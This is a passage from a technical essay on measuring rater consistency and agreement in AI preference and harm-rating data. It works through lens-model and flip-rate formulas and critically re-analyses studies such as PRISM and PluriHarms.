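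Correlations also miss differences in how harshly raters score. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts scored AI responses about mental health. One expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while a colleague used 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to different standards rather than chance. The two-rater equation would work poorly here because one expert's scores hardly vary, which leaves a regression little to explain. Comparing the raters' average scores does show the disagreement.

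### Low consistency in a steady rater

Carla's $R_s$ was only 0.6 because the researcher's list of cues was short. She would give the same answers if she saw the same pairs again. $R_s$ is low whenever the cue model is poor, even if the rater is perfectly consistent, so testing consistency requires showing the rater the same items twice.

Suppose a rater scores the same set of responses twice, a month apart. Each score is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the cue model's prediction, a stable part that the model misses, and a part that changes between occasions. If the total variance is 1 on both occasions, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the combined variance of the first two parts. The cue model accounts for $R_s^2$ of the total variance. With an $R_s$ of 0.70 and a retest correlation of 0.75, the variance divides as follows:

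| Part of the scores | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that the cue model captures | $0.70^2$ | 49% |
| Stable, but outside the cue model | $0.75 - 0.49$ | 26% |
| Changes between occasions | $1 - 0.75$ | 25% |

Someone who knew only $R_s$ would attribute 51% of the variance to inconsistency, about twice the true share. The 26% may come from cues that the researcher left out, or from a rule that no weighted sum can express, such as failing any answer with a dangerous error no matter how good the rest is.

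The subtraction assumes that the rater kept the same policy throughout. If she grew to dislike long answers between the sessions, a regression on the first session would still fit well, and the researcher would count her old weights as stable. To check for this, the researcher can use the first session's weights to predict the second session's scores. The correlation should again be about 0.70, and a clear drop means her policy changed. Memory is another problem, because a rater who remembers her earlier scores and repeats them will look more consistent than she is.

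The same caution applies to the older studies of expert judgment. Their average $R_s$ of about 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, and some unknown part of that was probably stable. The accuracy that the experts seem to have lost through inconsistency is therefore closer to an upper limit.

### Reading a cue and weighing it

A judge's ratings can change between occasions because the judge reads the cues differently each time or weighs the same reading differently. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) treats these two causes separately. Ben skims, so on a bad afternoon he may miss the sentence about warfarin. Another rater may notice it every time but sometimes decide that a friendly tone makes up for it. Highlighting the medical claims would help Ben but do little for the other rater, so if it raises retest agreement, faulty reading was part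 of the problem.

Stewart and Lusk worked with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A safety label can take this form if raters give the probability that a response breaks a written policy. The skill score compares the squared error with the error from always giving the average rate:

$$\text{skill} = r_a^2 - \left(r_a - \frac{s_s}{s_e}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{Y}_s - \bar{Y}_e}{s_e}\right)^2$$

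Here $s_s$ and $s_e$ are the standard deviations of the judgments and the criterion, and the bars mark averages. Five of the seven components determine the correlation. The other two, the subtracted terms, are biases that the ordinary lens model equation leaves out.

| Component | What it would mean for a safety rater |
|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | How far the true features of a response determine whether it breaks the policy |
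| Fidelity of the information system | Whether the rater sees those features properly, or the screen cuts off half the answer |
| Match with the environment | Knowledge of which features matter |
| Reliability of information acquisition | Reading the same response the same way each time |
| Reliability of information processing | Weighing the same reading the same way each time |
| Conditional bias | Probabilities too extreme or too timid for the rater's accuracy |
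| Unconditional bias | Probabilities too high or too low on average |

Suppose a rater's judgments correlate 0.8 with the criterion and have a suitable spread ($s_s/s_e = 0.8$), but she is too lenient by half a standard deviation of the criterion. Her skill is $0.64 - 0 - 0.25 = 0.39$, more than a third lower than the 0.64 she would have without the leniency.

### Too few labels per rater

A regression with many cues and few labels fits accidents in the data as well as the policy. This distorts the two main terms in opposite directions. Take a rater with perfect knowledge and a true consistency of 0.70, twelve cues, and criterion weights that the researcher happens to know exactly. On average, an ordinary regression would give roughly these results:

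| Labels from the rater | Apparent $R_s$ | Apparent $G$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

With 24 labels, a fully informed but inconsistent rater looks fairly consistent and somewhat ignorant. The product of the two estimates is still correct, so her achievement doesn't reveal the mistake. Cross-validation, which tests the weights on items that were not used in the regression, exposes the inflated fit. In Laubrock's analysis of 300 messages with 34 cues, predictability ($R_e$) dropped from 0.56 to 0.40 under cross-validation.

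The PRISM raters gave about 21 scores each. Chen and colleagues estimated each rater's weights separately from two random halves of that rater's conversations, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. The raters did differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they rewarded longer responses. Simulations with differences of that size produced correlations almost as low, so the weak agreement was due to too little data per rater rather than a lack of stable policies.

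A hierarchical model proposed in a recent preprint, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, may offer a remedy. The usual method of estimating $G$ runs a separate regression for each person. The hierarchical model estimates everyone's weights together and assumes that they come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for a person with few judgments closer to the group average. In the preprint's simulations, the usual estimate of $G$ could be badly biased when the researcher omitted cues or interactions between them, or assumed the wrong shape for a relationship. The hierarchical estimates were much more accurate in those conditions.

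In *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder applied the approach to five datasets in which people predicted whether they would remember an item. They concluded that separate regressions overfit and so underestimate $G$, and that people judge their own memory better than researchers had assumed. If this carries over to AI labels, a conventional analysis would attribute too much error to missing knowledge.

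Hierarchical estimation can miss someone like Ana. If she labels only twenty items and most of her colleagues know pharmacology, the model pulls her estimated policy toward theirs and makes her look better informed than she is. The method is therefore safer for describing a workforce than for deciding whom to train.

### Choices between two responses

Linear regression suits scores better than choices. Suppose a rater computes a weighted sum for each response without error and always picks the response with the higher sum. Her choices take only two values, but the difference between the sums varies continuously. If the differences are normally distributed, their correlation with her choices is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so a linear regression gives her an $R_s$ of 0.80 even though she is perfectly consistent. Counting how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again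 avoids this problem and requires no cues.

Let $e$ be the flip rate, the chance that a rater on one occasion departs from her usual choice for that pair. She gives the same label twice if she flips on neither occasion or on both, so her retest agreement is

$$S = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for $e$, and taking the answer below one half because a usual choice is by definition the more frequent one, gives

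$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2S-1}}{2}$$

Ben's flip rate of 0.2 gives a retest agreement of $S = 0.68$. Conversely, a retest agreement of 80% implies a flip rate of 11%, not 20%, because a flip on either occasion alone makes the two labels differ.

Now take two raters with the same flip rate whose usual choices match on a share $p$ of the pairs. Where their usual choices match, they agree if neither flips or both do, which has probability $S$. Where their usual choices differ, they agree only if exactly one of them flips, which has probability $1-S$. Their inter-rater agreement is therefore

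$$A = pS + (1-p)(1-S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{A + S - 1}{2S - 1}$$

The InstructGPT raters' agreement rate, $A$, was 72.6%, which is hard to interpret without $S$. If the raters never flipped, their usual choices differed on 27% of pairs. If they all had the same usual choices, they flipped 16% of the time. If they flipped 10% of the time, $p$ would be 85%. The published agreement rate is consistent with all three explanations, which call for different remedies.

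For raters with different flip rates, the relation becomes

$$2A - 1 = (2p-1)\sqrt{2S_1-1}\,\sqrt{2S_2-1}$$

This formula has the same form as the main part of the two-rater lens equation, with $2p-1$ replacing $G_{12}$ and the two square roots replacing $R_1$ and $R_2$. Unlike $R_1$ and $R_2$, the square roots come from repeated labels, so they measure actual wavering and do not depend on a list of cues. For Ana, who never flips, and Ben, whose usual choices match hers on 80% of pairs, the formula gives the 68% agreement in the earlier example.

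### Where the flip formulas fail

The formulas assume that every pair has the same flip rate and that flips are independent. The first assumption fails when some pairs are closer than others. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 2%, and half are close, with a flip rate of 38%. The average flip rate is 20%, but retest agreement is 74%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 15% under the formula.

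The error in $p$ can be much larger. If two such raters have the same usual choice on every easy pair but on only half the close ones, the true value of $p$ is 75%. They will agree on 73% of all pairs, which the formula converts to a $p$ of 97%. The estimate leaves out nearly all the difference between their policies because they differ only on the close pairs, where both raters are least consistent. A developer could reduce this error by asking raters how strongly they prefer a response and computing $S$ and $A$ separately for strong and weak preferences.

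Flips may also depend on one another. Two tired raters who skim the same long answer may miss the same sentence, which raises $A$ and makes their policies look more alike. If a rater remembers her first label, that raises $S$. An $A$ clearly above $S$ is a warning sign, because under the simple model two raters can't agree with each other more often than each agrees with herself.

When raters label safety, they may call a harmful response harmless more often than they call a harmless one harmful, and a single flip rate doesn't show this difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings. With a criterion to check labels against, a developer can count missed harms and false alarms separately.

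### The smallest dataset that separates the sources

Measuring retest agreement requires repeated items, measuring $p$ requires two raters on the same items, and measuring knowledge requires a criterion. A small study could combine all three. Two raters label the same 400 pairs. Some weeks later, each rater relabels 200 of those pairs, unmarked and mixed with new ones. The two responses in each repeated pair swap sides, so that a habit of picking the left one shows up as changed answers. For another 200 of the 400, drawn at random, an expert or a reliable reference determines which response is correct. The draw has to be random because pairs that are easy to check may also be easy to judge. If an expert supplies the criterion, the expert should also label some pairs twice, since the expert's slips would otherwise count as the raters' errors.

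The repeats need the largest share of the effort. If retest agreement is 80% over 100 repeats, the 95% interval for the flip rate is about 6% to 17%. With 400 repeats, counted across both raters, it narrows to 9–14%. Coding a dozen cues for the 400 pairs is optional, but it would show which features the raters rely on, and so what a lesson should cover.

The criterion adds one more formula. If a rater's usual choice is correct on a share $q$ of pairs, her accuracy on a single occasion is

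$$a = q(1-e) + (1-q)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

Ana and Ben both have an accuracy of 80%. For Ana, $q$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0, while for Ben, $q$ is 1 and $e$ is 0.2.

Suppose the study finds that both raters have a retest agreement of 82% and an accuracy of 74%, and that their inter-rater agreement is 70%. The flip rate is then 10% and $q$ is 80%. If the raters stopped flipping, their accuracy would rise to 80%. If they learned the correct answer to every pair but kept flipping, it would rise to 90%. Teaching could therefore raise accuracy more than shorter shifts could, although a real lesson would not correct every error.

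The same figures, which put $p$ at 81%, also imply that the raters share errors. If each rater's usual choice is wrong on 20% of pairs and the two usual choices match on 81%, both must be wrong on about 11%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4%. So on more than half of the pairs where one rater's usual choice is wrong, the other's is wrong too, and having one check the other's work would not correct those errors.

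## When the same person compares the same answers twice

Published retests of preference labels are rare, and the clearest recent one is small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants from the online research platform Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, once with access to nine entries from the participant's personal memories and once without. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

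The setting suits a test of consistency because the questions and memories were the participants' own, and participants were asked which answer they would prefer to receive. They could be mistaken about a fact in an answer, but nobody else could know better which answer they preferred.

| First judgment | Same side three days later | Retest agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
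| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The last column comes from the retest formula in the previous section, and the overall flip rate happens to equal Ben's.

These figures are rough because there are so few repeats. The 95% interval for overall retest agreement is about 57% to 79%, which implies a flip rate between 12% and 31%. Both ranges are too narrow, because the 75 repeats come from only ten people and one erratic person could move the total. For slight preferences, the interval includes 50%, the agreement expected from random choices. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six.

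The flip rates may also be too high, because some of the 24 misses may be changes from "slightly better" to "about the same" rather than reversals. On the other hand, a language model picked the 15 pairs with the largest differences in substance from 100 candidates for each participant. Ordinary preference data contain closer pairs, on which people may waver more.

Because of this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs. Developers who keep only which response won give a slight preference as much weight as a strong one. If the flip rates in the table are about right, raters depart from their own usual choice twice as often when their preference is slight as when it is strong.

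### Near-duplicates in PRISM

PRISM, the 2023 collection of live conversations, contains accidental repeats because participants typed their own messages and some typed the same message more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used these cases to argue that many labels do not record a real preference. They compared pairs of ratings that one person gave to responses to identical or nearly identical prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

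That is not a flip rate, because in 71 of the 136 pairs the rater scored two different responses, which may well have deserved different scores. The responses were identical in the other 65 pairs, and the prompts were identical in all but one of the 136.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much higher figure for the median rater, who was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs. This figure almost certainly comes from a larger pool in their appendix, where the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them differ by 15 points or more. A median across raters can also exceed a pooled rate if a few consistent raters supply most of the pairs, but the larger pool is a simpler explanation. The average gap of 23.7 points reported beside the 683 pairs seems to come from the larger pool too. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining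 136 would have to differ by about 60 on average to produce that gap, but the exact repeats among them differ by only 35.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how up to four models answered each opening message and the participant rated every answer. Four answers make six pairs, so the 8,011 opening turns alone could supply about 48,000 pairs with identical prompts. This method counts a rater as inconsistent when she gives a good answer 80 and a poor one 50, even though she is rating them as she should. The 56.4% therefore probably mostly measures how much the models' answers differed.

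### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. The two scores differed by between 15 and 90 points, and by 35 on average. They selected these pairs because the scores differed, and they do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The 44 cases can therefore show what kinds of inconsistency occur, but not how common inconsistency is. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups.

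| Reading of the inconsistency | Pairs | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion to report | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the response or the task | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
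| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the cases about opinions or values. This pattern follows largely from how they sorted, though they take it as evidence that the groups capture real distinctions. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce identical ratings.

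The factual cases fit the scheme least well. One rater scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, at 89 one time and 15 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a non-attitude because the content gives no basis for a strong preference. But the explanation can be judged on accuracy, and it is correct, so a score of 15 looks more like a simple mistake than a missing opinion.

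PRISM's interface may have caused some of the swings. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and never saw the number, so they could not reproduce an earlier score exactly even if they remembered the answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to individual ratings. In opening turns, participants also scored several answers together, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a livelier one. In later turns, they scored two samples from a single model side by side. For a simple message the two samples could be identical, and the filter would then count them as a repeat even though the rater scored both in the same turn.

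A rater's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. A rater in a harsher mood may score both answers 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. A reward model that learns from comparisons would receive the same label either way.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. They wrote new prompts and talked with four models, so they did not rate their old answers again. The study also had GPT-4o simulate each participant from their profile. The simulations ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but on individual judgments they agreed with participants far less than participants agreed with themselves. People's choices therefore contain a good deal of stable information that a simulation from their profiles misses.

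### A task with steadier repeats

Some judgments about AI text are much more repeatable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight raters to score how similar two chatbot responses were overall, in meaning and in form, each from 1 to 5. The study included 24 repeated judgments of each kind. Raters gave the same score both times in 16 of the 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for meaning and 19 for form, and no second score differed from the first by more than one point.

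That makes 53 exact matches out of 72, or 74%. This is close to the 68% in the memory study, but the test was harder because raters had to repeat the same score out of five, not just choose the same side. The mismatches were also small. Nobody called two responses nearly identical once and completely different the other time, which would be the equivalent of scoring a greeting 10 and then 100. The scale's concrete endpoints may be part of the reason. A score of 1 meant that the responses were as different as two answers to the question could be.

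Different raters agreed only modestly, however, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.61 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement). Each rater seems to have applied a fairly steady standard, but not the same one as the others. If so, discussing examples of similar form would help more than asking each rater to look again.

### Agreement between raters

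Researchers report agreement between raters far more often than retest agreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger recent datasets, in which experts compared pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The 16 experts all had at least a master's degree, and each of the 5,651 pairs went to three of them. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts. The researchers deliberately made the pairs difficult by discarding weak reports and keeping the two best for each question.

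Agreement on shorter answers is similar. For *HREF*, a test of how well models follow instructions, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four labels for each of 1,752 comparisons. A rater matched the most common label among the other three 67.0% of the time. Agreement was 71.9% when the task supplied a passage that contained the answer, but 59.5% for questions without one, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to differences in content, detail and tone among open-ended answers. Missing knowledge is another possible cause, because raters without a passage to check against may have to guess.

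How a study treats ties can change these figures a great deal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but they contradicted each other on only 10%, because in most of their disagreements one of them had called a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that two groups of raters matched on 70% of 209 comparisons and reached opposite verdicts on 4.5%. When researchers forbid ties, as Lv and colleagues did, many of the disagreements that would have involved a tie become either agreements or contradictions.

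None of these figures shows by itself how much of the disagreement comes from people who waver. The memory study has the opposite limitation. Each participant judged answers to her own questions, so there was no second rater to compare her with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone else had judged the same pairs and agreed with 65% of her labels. With a retest agreement of 68% for both people, the earlier formula for matching usual choices gives

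$$p = \frac{0.65+0.68-1}{2 \times 0.68-1} = \frac{0.33}{0.36} \approx 0.92$$

Their usual choices would match on about 92% of pairs. If both stopped wavering, they would disagree on 8% of pairs instead of 35%.

Real figures from different tasks can't be combined this way. If we replace the invented 65% with the 71.4% from the research reports, the experts' usual choices would have to match on 109% of pairs, which is impossible. The experts were supposed to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and they probably wavered less than people in a half-hour online study. The small sample also makes the 92% uncertain. It would fall to 76% if the true retest agreement were 79%, the top of its interval, and rise to 100% if the agreement were 65%.

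Agreement between raters also varies widely by task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisits 14 studies in which people labeled texts. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. Agreement on preference labels varies too. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 on 400 comparisons of replies in dementia care, a subject on which reasonable people may differ. This was higher than the experts' figure for research reports.

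### Why a rater changes her answer

Inattention is the simplest explanation. A rater who gives 47 points to a reply that merely repeats her question has probably not read it. Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. This makes it unlikely that careless people cause the whole problem, but it doesn't rule out lapses by someone like Ben, who reads carefully at noon, when he would pass an attention check, and skims at six.

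Close calls must account for some of the changes, but probably not all, since 12 of the 46 strong preferences in the memory study did not hold up on a second look. Some of those 12 may still have been close calls, because the "much better" rating came from a single session and may have reflected a passing reaction. Changing one's mind on a close call does not necessarily spoil a dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B three times in four has a weak preference for A, and that training on her choices can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model would convert those choices into a modest score gap of 1.1.

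Sometimes a rater has no existing ranking and builds one from whatever considerations come to mind. For this explanation, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research on judgment, including the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on how people construct preferences. The neutral reply about Kanye West seems balanced to a rater when she is thinking about fairness, but evasive when she wants a direct answer. Clearer instructions could help here. Lv and colleagues told their experts how to rank conflicting considerations, with whether a report answered the question first and how coherent it was last.

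A rater may also have no preference. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were barely related. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models quality checks in which a rater sometimes labels at random, and random labels agree half the time. Under that model, a retest agreement of 68% could mean either that the rater picks at random on 64% of pairs and always gives the same answer on the other 36%, or that she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time on every pair.

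These two raters are hard to tell apart by repeating the question. Both would give three identical labels on 52% of pairs, so a third round doesn't help distinguish them. With a fourth round, the rater who sometimes guesses would give four identical labels on 44% of pairs and the other on 41%, a difference that only a large study could detect. Letting raters say that they have no preference takes less work than adding rounds. Lv and colleagues decided against it because ties in their pilot studies were concentrated on borderline pairs, but those are also the pairs where a forced choice is most likely to record a guess.

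The distinction affects how accurate a model can be. A model that always predicted the usual choice of the rater who might flip on any pair would match 80% of her labels. For the rater who guesses on most pairs, no model could do better than 68%. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement among their experts as a practical upper limit on accuracy, and conclude that their best model, at 65.7%, is already near it. That is correct if experts always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. But if opinion divides 83 to 17 on every pair, agreement is still 71.4%, and a model that always picked the more popular answer would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time, so their best model might have far more room to improve.

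### Shifts that affect many labels at once

The label changes discussed so far were separate events, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider changes that push many labels in the same direction. They define a rater state shift as a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-regulation caused by working conditions and outside pressures. They are mainly concerned that people who work under prolonged distress may start to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

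They describe the effect with a simple mixture. Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters prefer the comforting response under normal conditions, $f$ the share of labels that raters give in the shifted state, and $\delta$ the change in probability that the state causes. The preference that reaches the reward model is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If raters give 20% of labels in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of the answers, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove this shift. If raters who work together also share moods, each extra label adds less information than it would if the raters were independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

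The move from 50% to 53% raises the comforting response's reward by only 0.12 relative to the alternative, but training the language model can enlarge the difference. In the idealized case, training multiplies the odds of producing the comforting response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

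All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence of such a shift in preference labels. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Strain could affect preference labels if the people who give them also do that work, or if the responses they compare concern abuse or suicide.

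An ordinary retest could easily miss the problem. A rater who is under the same strain on both days will repeat her shifted choice, so her retest agreement will be high. If her colleagues are under the same strain, inter-rater agreement will be high too. While the strain lasts, it produces shared error, just as Ana's false belief does.

To detect a systematic shift in raters' judgments, developers would have to repeat items under different conditions, for example before and after a long run of distressing prompts, and check which way the labels change. Suppose raters judge 200 pairs at both times and change their minds on 40. If the changes are random, about 20 should go toward the more comforting response and 20 away from it. A split of 30 to 10 would be strong evidence of a shift, even though retest agreement is 80% in both cases.

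## Inconsistent harm ratings in safety data

Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied preference labels in PRISM, also looked for inconsistency in harm ratings. They used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built to study disagreement, in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 requests that someone might send to a chatbot. The raters imagined that the chatbot gave a helpful and accurate reply and scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale and a question about child trafficking marked the top.

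For each of 5,692 seed requests, a language model wrote eleven versions that ranged from harmless to plainly harmful. Li and colleagues chose 150 of these versions as prompts, with at most two from any seed, and aimed to take 64% from the middle three levels of harm. The prompts are therefore harder to judge than most safety data, which contain many clear cases.

The raters seem to have understood the task. Eight of the original 108 failed attention checks and were dropped, and the others rated a few plainly harmful prompts 92 on average and a few plainly harmless ones 7. But the median rater spent only 65 minutes on the whole session, including 60 survey questions, which left less than 25 seconds per prompt on average.

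### Seven pairs of similar prompts

No PluriHarms rater scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They used a language model's embeddings to find seven such pairs, which gave 673 observations. Each observation was one rater's two scores for a pair. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and decided which prompt was worse in the other four, using criteria such as the age of the potential victim or the amount of graphic detail.

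| Subject of the pair | Expected scores | Average scores | Inconsistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Sabotaging a nuclear reactor | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First higher | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| Records of school pupils | Second higher | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
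| Cruelty to a cat | Second higher | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second higher | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

A rater counts as inconsistent on an equivalent pair if her two scores differ by more than 30 points, and on any other pair if she scores the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. By these rules, 16.7% of observations on equivalent pairs and 7.9% on other pairs were inconsistent.

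In the most extreme case, one rater scored two prompts 100 and 0, although both asked for help pushing a reactor past its safe limits while defeating its protections. The prompts used different technical terms, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she was responding to the wording and had no settled view of the request itself.

The raters may not have seen the two reactor prompts as equivalent, though. They scored the second one 15 points lower on average, perhaps because it sounds more like an engineering task. Excluding this pair lowers the share of inconsistent observations on equivalent pairs from 16.7% to 13.2%.

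The prompts about the app have nearly equal averages, but they also differ in substance. One asks how a researcher would find flaws "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. For the self-injury pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated protective purpose as a good reason for a lower score, and a rater could reasonably apply the same rule here. The two prompts are also so similar that they probably came from the same seed, and if so, the language model Li and colleagues used wrote them to differ in harmfulness.

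Ghafouri and colleagues also report a broader figure, counting 240 of the 673 observations (35.7%) as inconsistent because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This figure is harder to defend because about 106 of those 240 come from raters who scored the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected. Only 78 observations (11.6%) broke the rules described above.

Even a real inconsistency between two wordings doesn't show that a rater would change her ratings if asked again. Suppose she recognizes the danger in one reactor prompt but doesn't understand the terms in the other. She would give the same 100 and 0 next month, so her retest agreement would be perfect. She has the same problem as Ana. The rater who gave 100 to a prompt about tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version is more likely to have made a careless error, since the second prompt takes no more technical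 knowledge to understand than the first.

### What the inconsistency ratio measures

Ghafouri and colleagues base their claims about the consequences of inconsistency on a different measure. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, with the help of three language models, and kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they computed

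$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme, and the denominator is the variance expected in an equally large random selection of her scores. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

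When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the ratio and the mean harm score had a correlation of −0.65. They conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, so inconsistency makes content look safer than it is.

One possible problem is a ceiling effect. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores would automatically come with apparent consistency. Dividing by each rater's own spread removes part of this effect, because a narrow range lowers both variances. The paper's appendices do not discuss whether the remaining effect matters. The following argument is not in the paper, but it relies only on the definition of the ratio.

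The ratio never compares two scores for the same prompt. The prompts in a theme differ in harmfulness, as Li and colleagues intended, so a rater who notices the differences will give varied scores. Suppose all prompts are split equally between mild, middling and severe, but one theme has one mild prompt, five middling and four severe. Two raters score every prompt either 0 or 100 and would give the same scores again.

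| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scored 100 | Middling and severe | Severe only |
| Average score, all prompts | 67 | 33 |
| Variance, all prompts | about 2,200 | about 2,200 |
| Variance within the theme | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Inconsistency ratio | about 0.45 | about 1.2 |

Both raters are perfectly consistent, but the ratio makes the strict one look stable and the lenient one look worse than random. A third rater who read only far enough to see each prompt's subject, and gave every prompt in the theme 100, would have a ratio of 0, the best possible.

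In a theme with mostly mild prompts, the strict rater would have the higher ratio. Whether the measure favors strict raters overall therefore depends on how severe the prompts in the themes are compared with the dataset as a whole. They are probably more severe, because the language models had instructions to assign a theme only if it was explicitly relevant, and a harmless prompt is less likely to fit a category such as self-harm.

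In a statistical model of the ratios, reported in the appendices, the theme accounts for about half of the unexplained variance and the rater for only about a ninth. This also fits the explanation that the ratio mostly reflects how widely the prompts in a theme vary.

The correlation of −0.65 is weak evidence that inconsistent raters are lenient. The claim could still be true, since a rater who skims is likely to overlook dangers. A better test would be to show raters the same prompts again and count how many scores rise and how many fall. With the existing data, researchers could simulate perfectly consistent raters who are as strict or lenient as the real ones, and see how much of the correlation still appears.

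Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". According to their appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of both comparisons, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

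Either way, the filter removed half the raters, not just a few unreliable ones. The remaining half was also stricter, so some borderline prompts would be relabeled "harmful" whatever made those raters stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the raters at random, and they leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Raters who keep disagreeing

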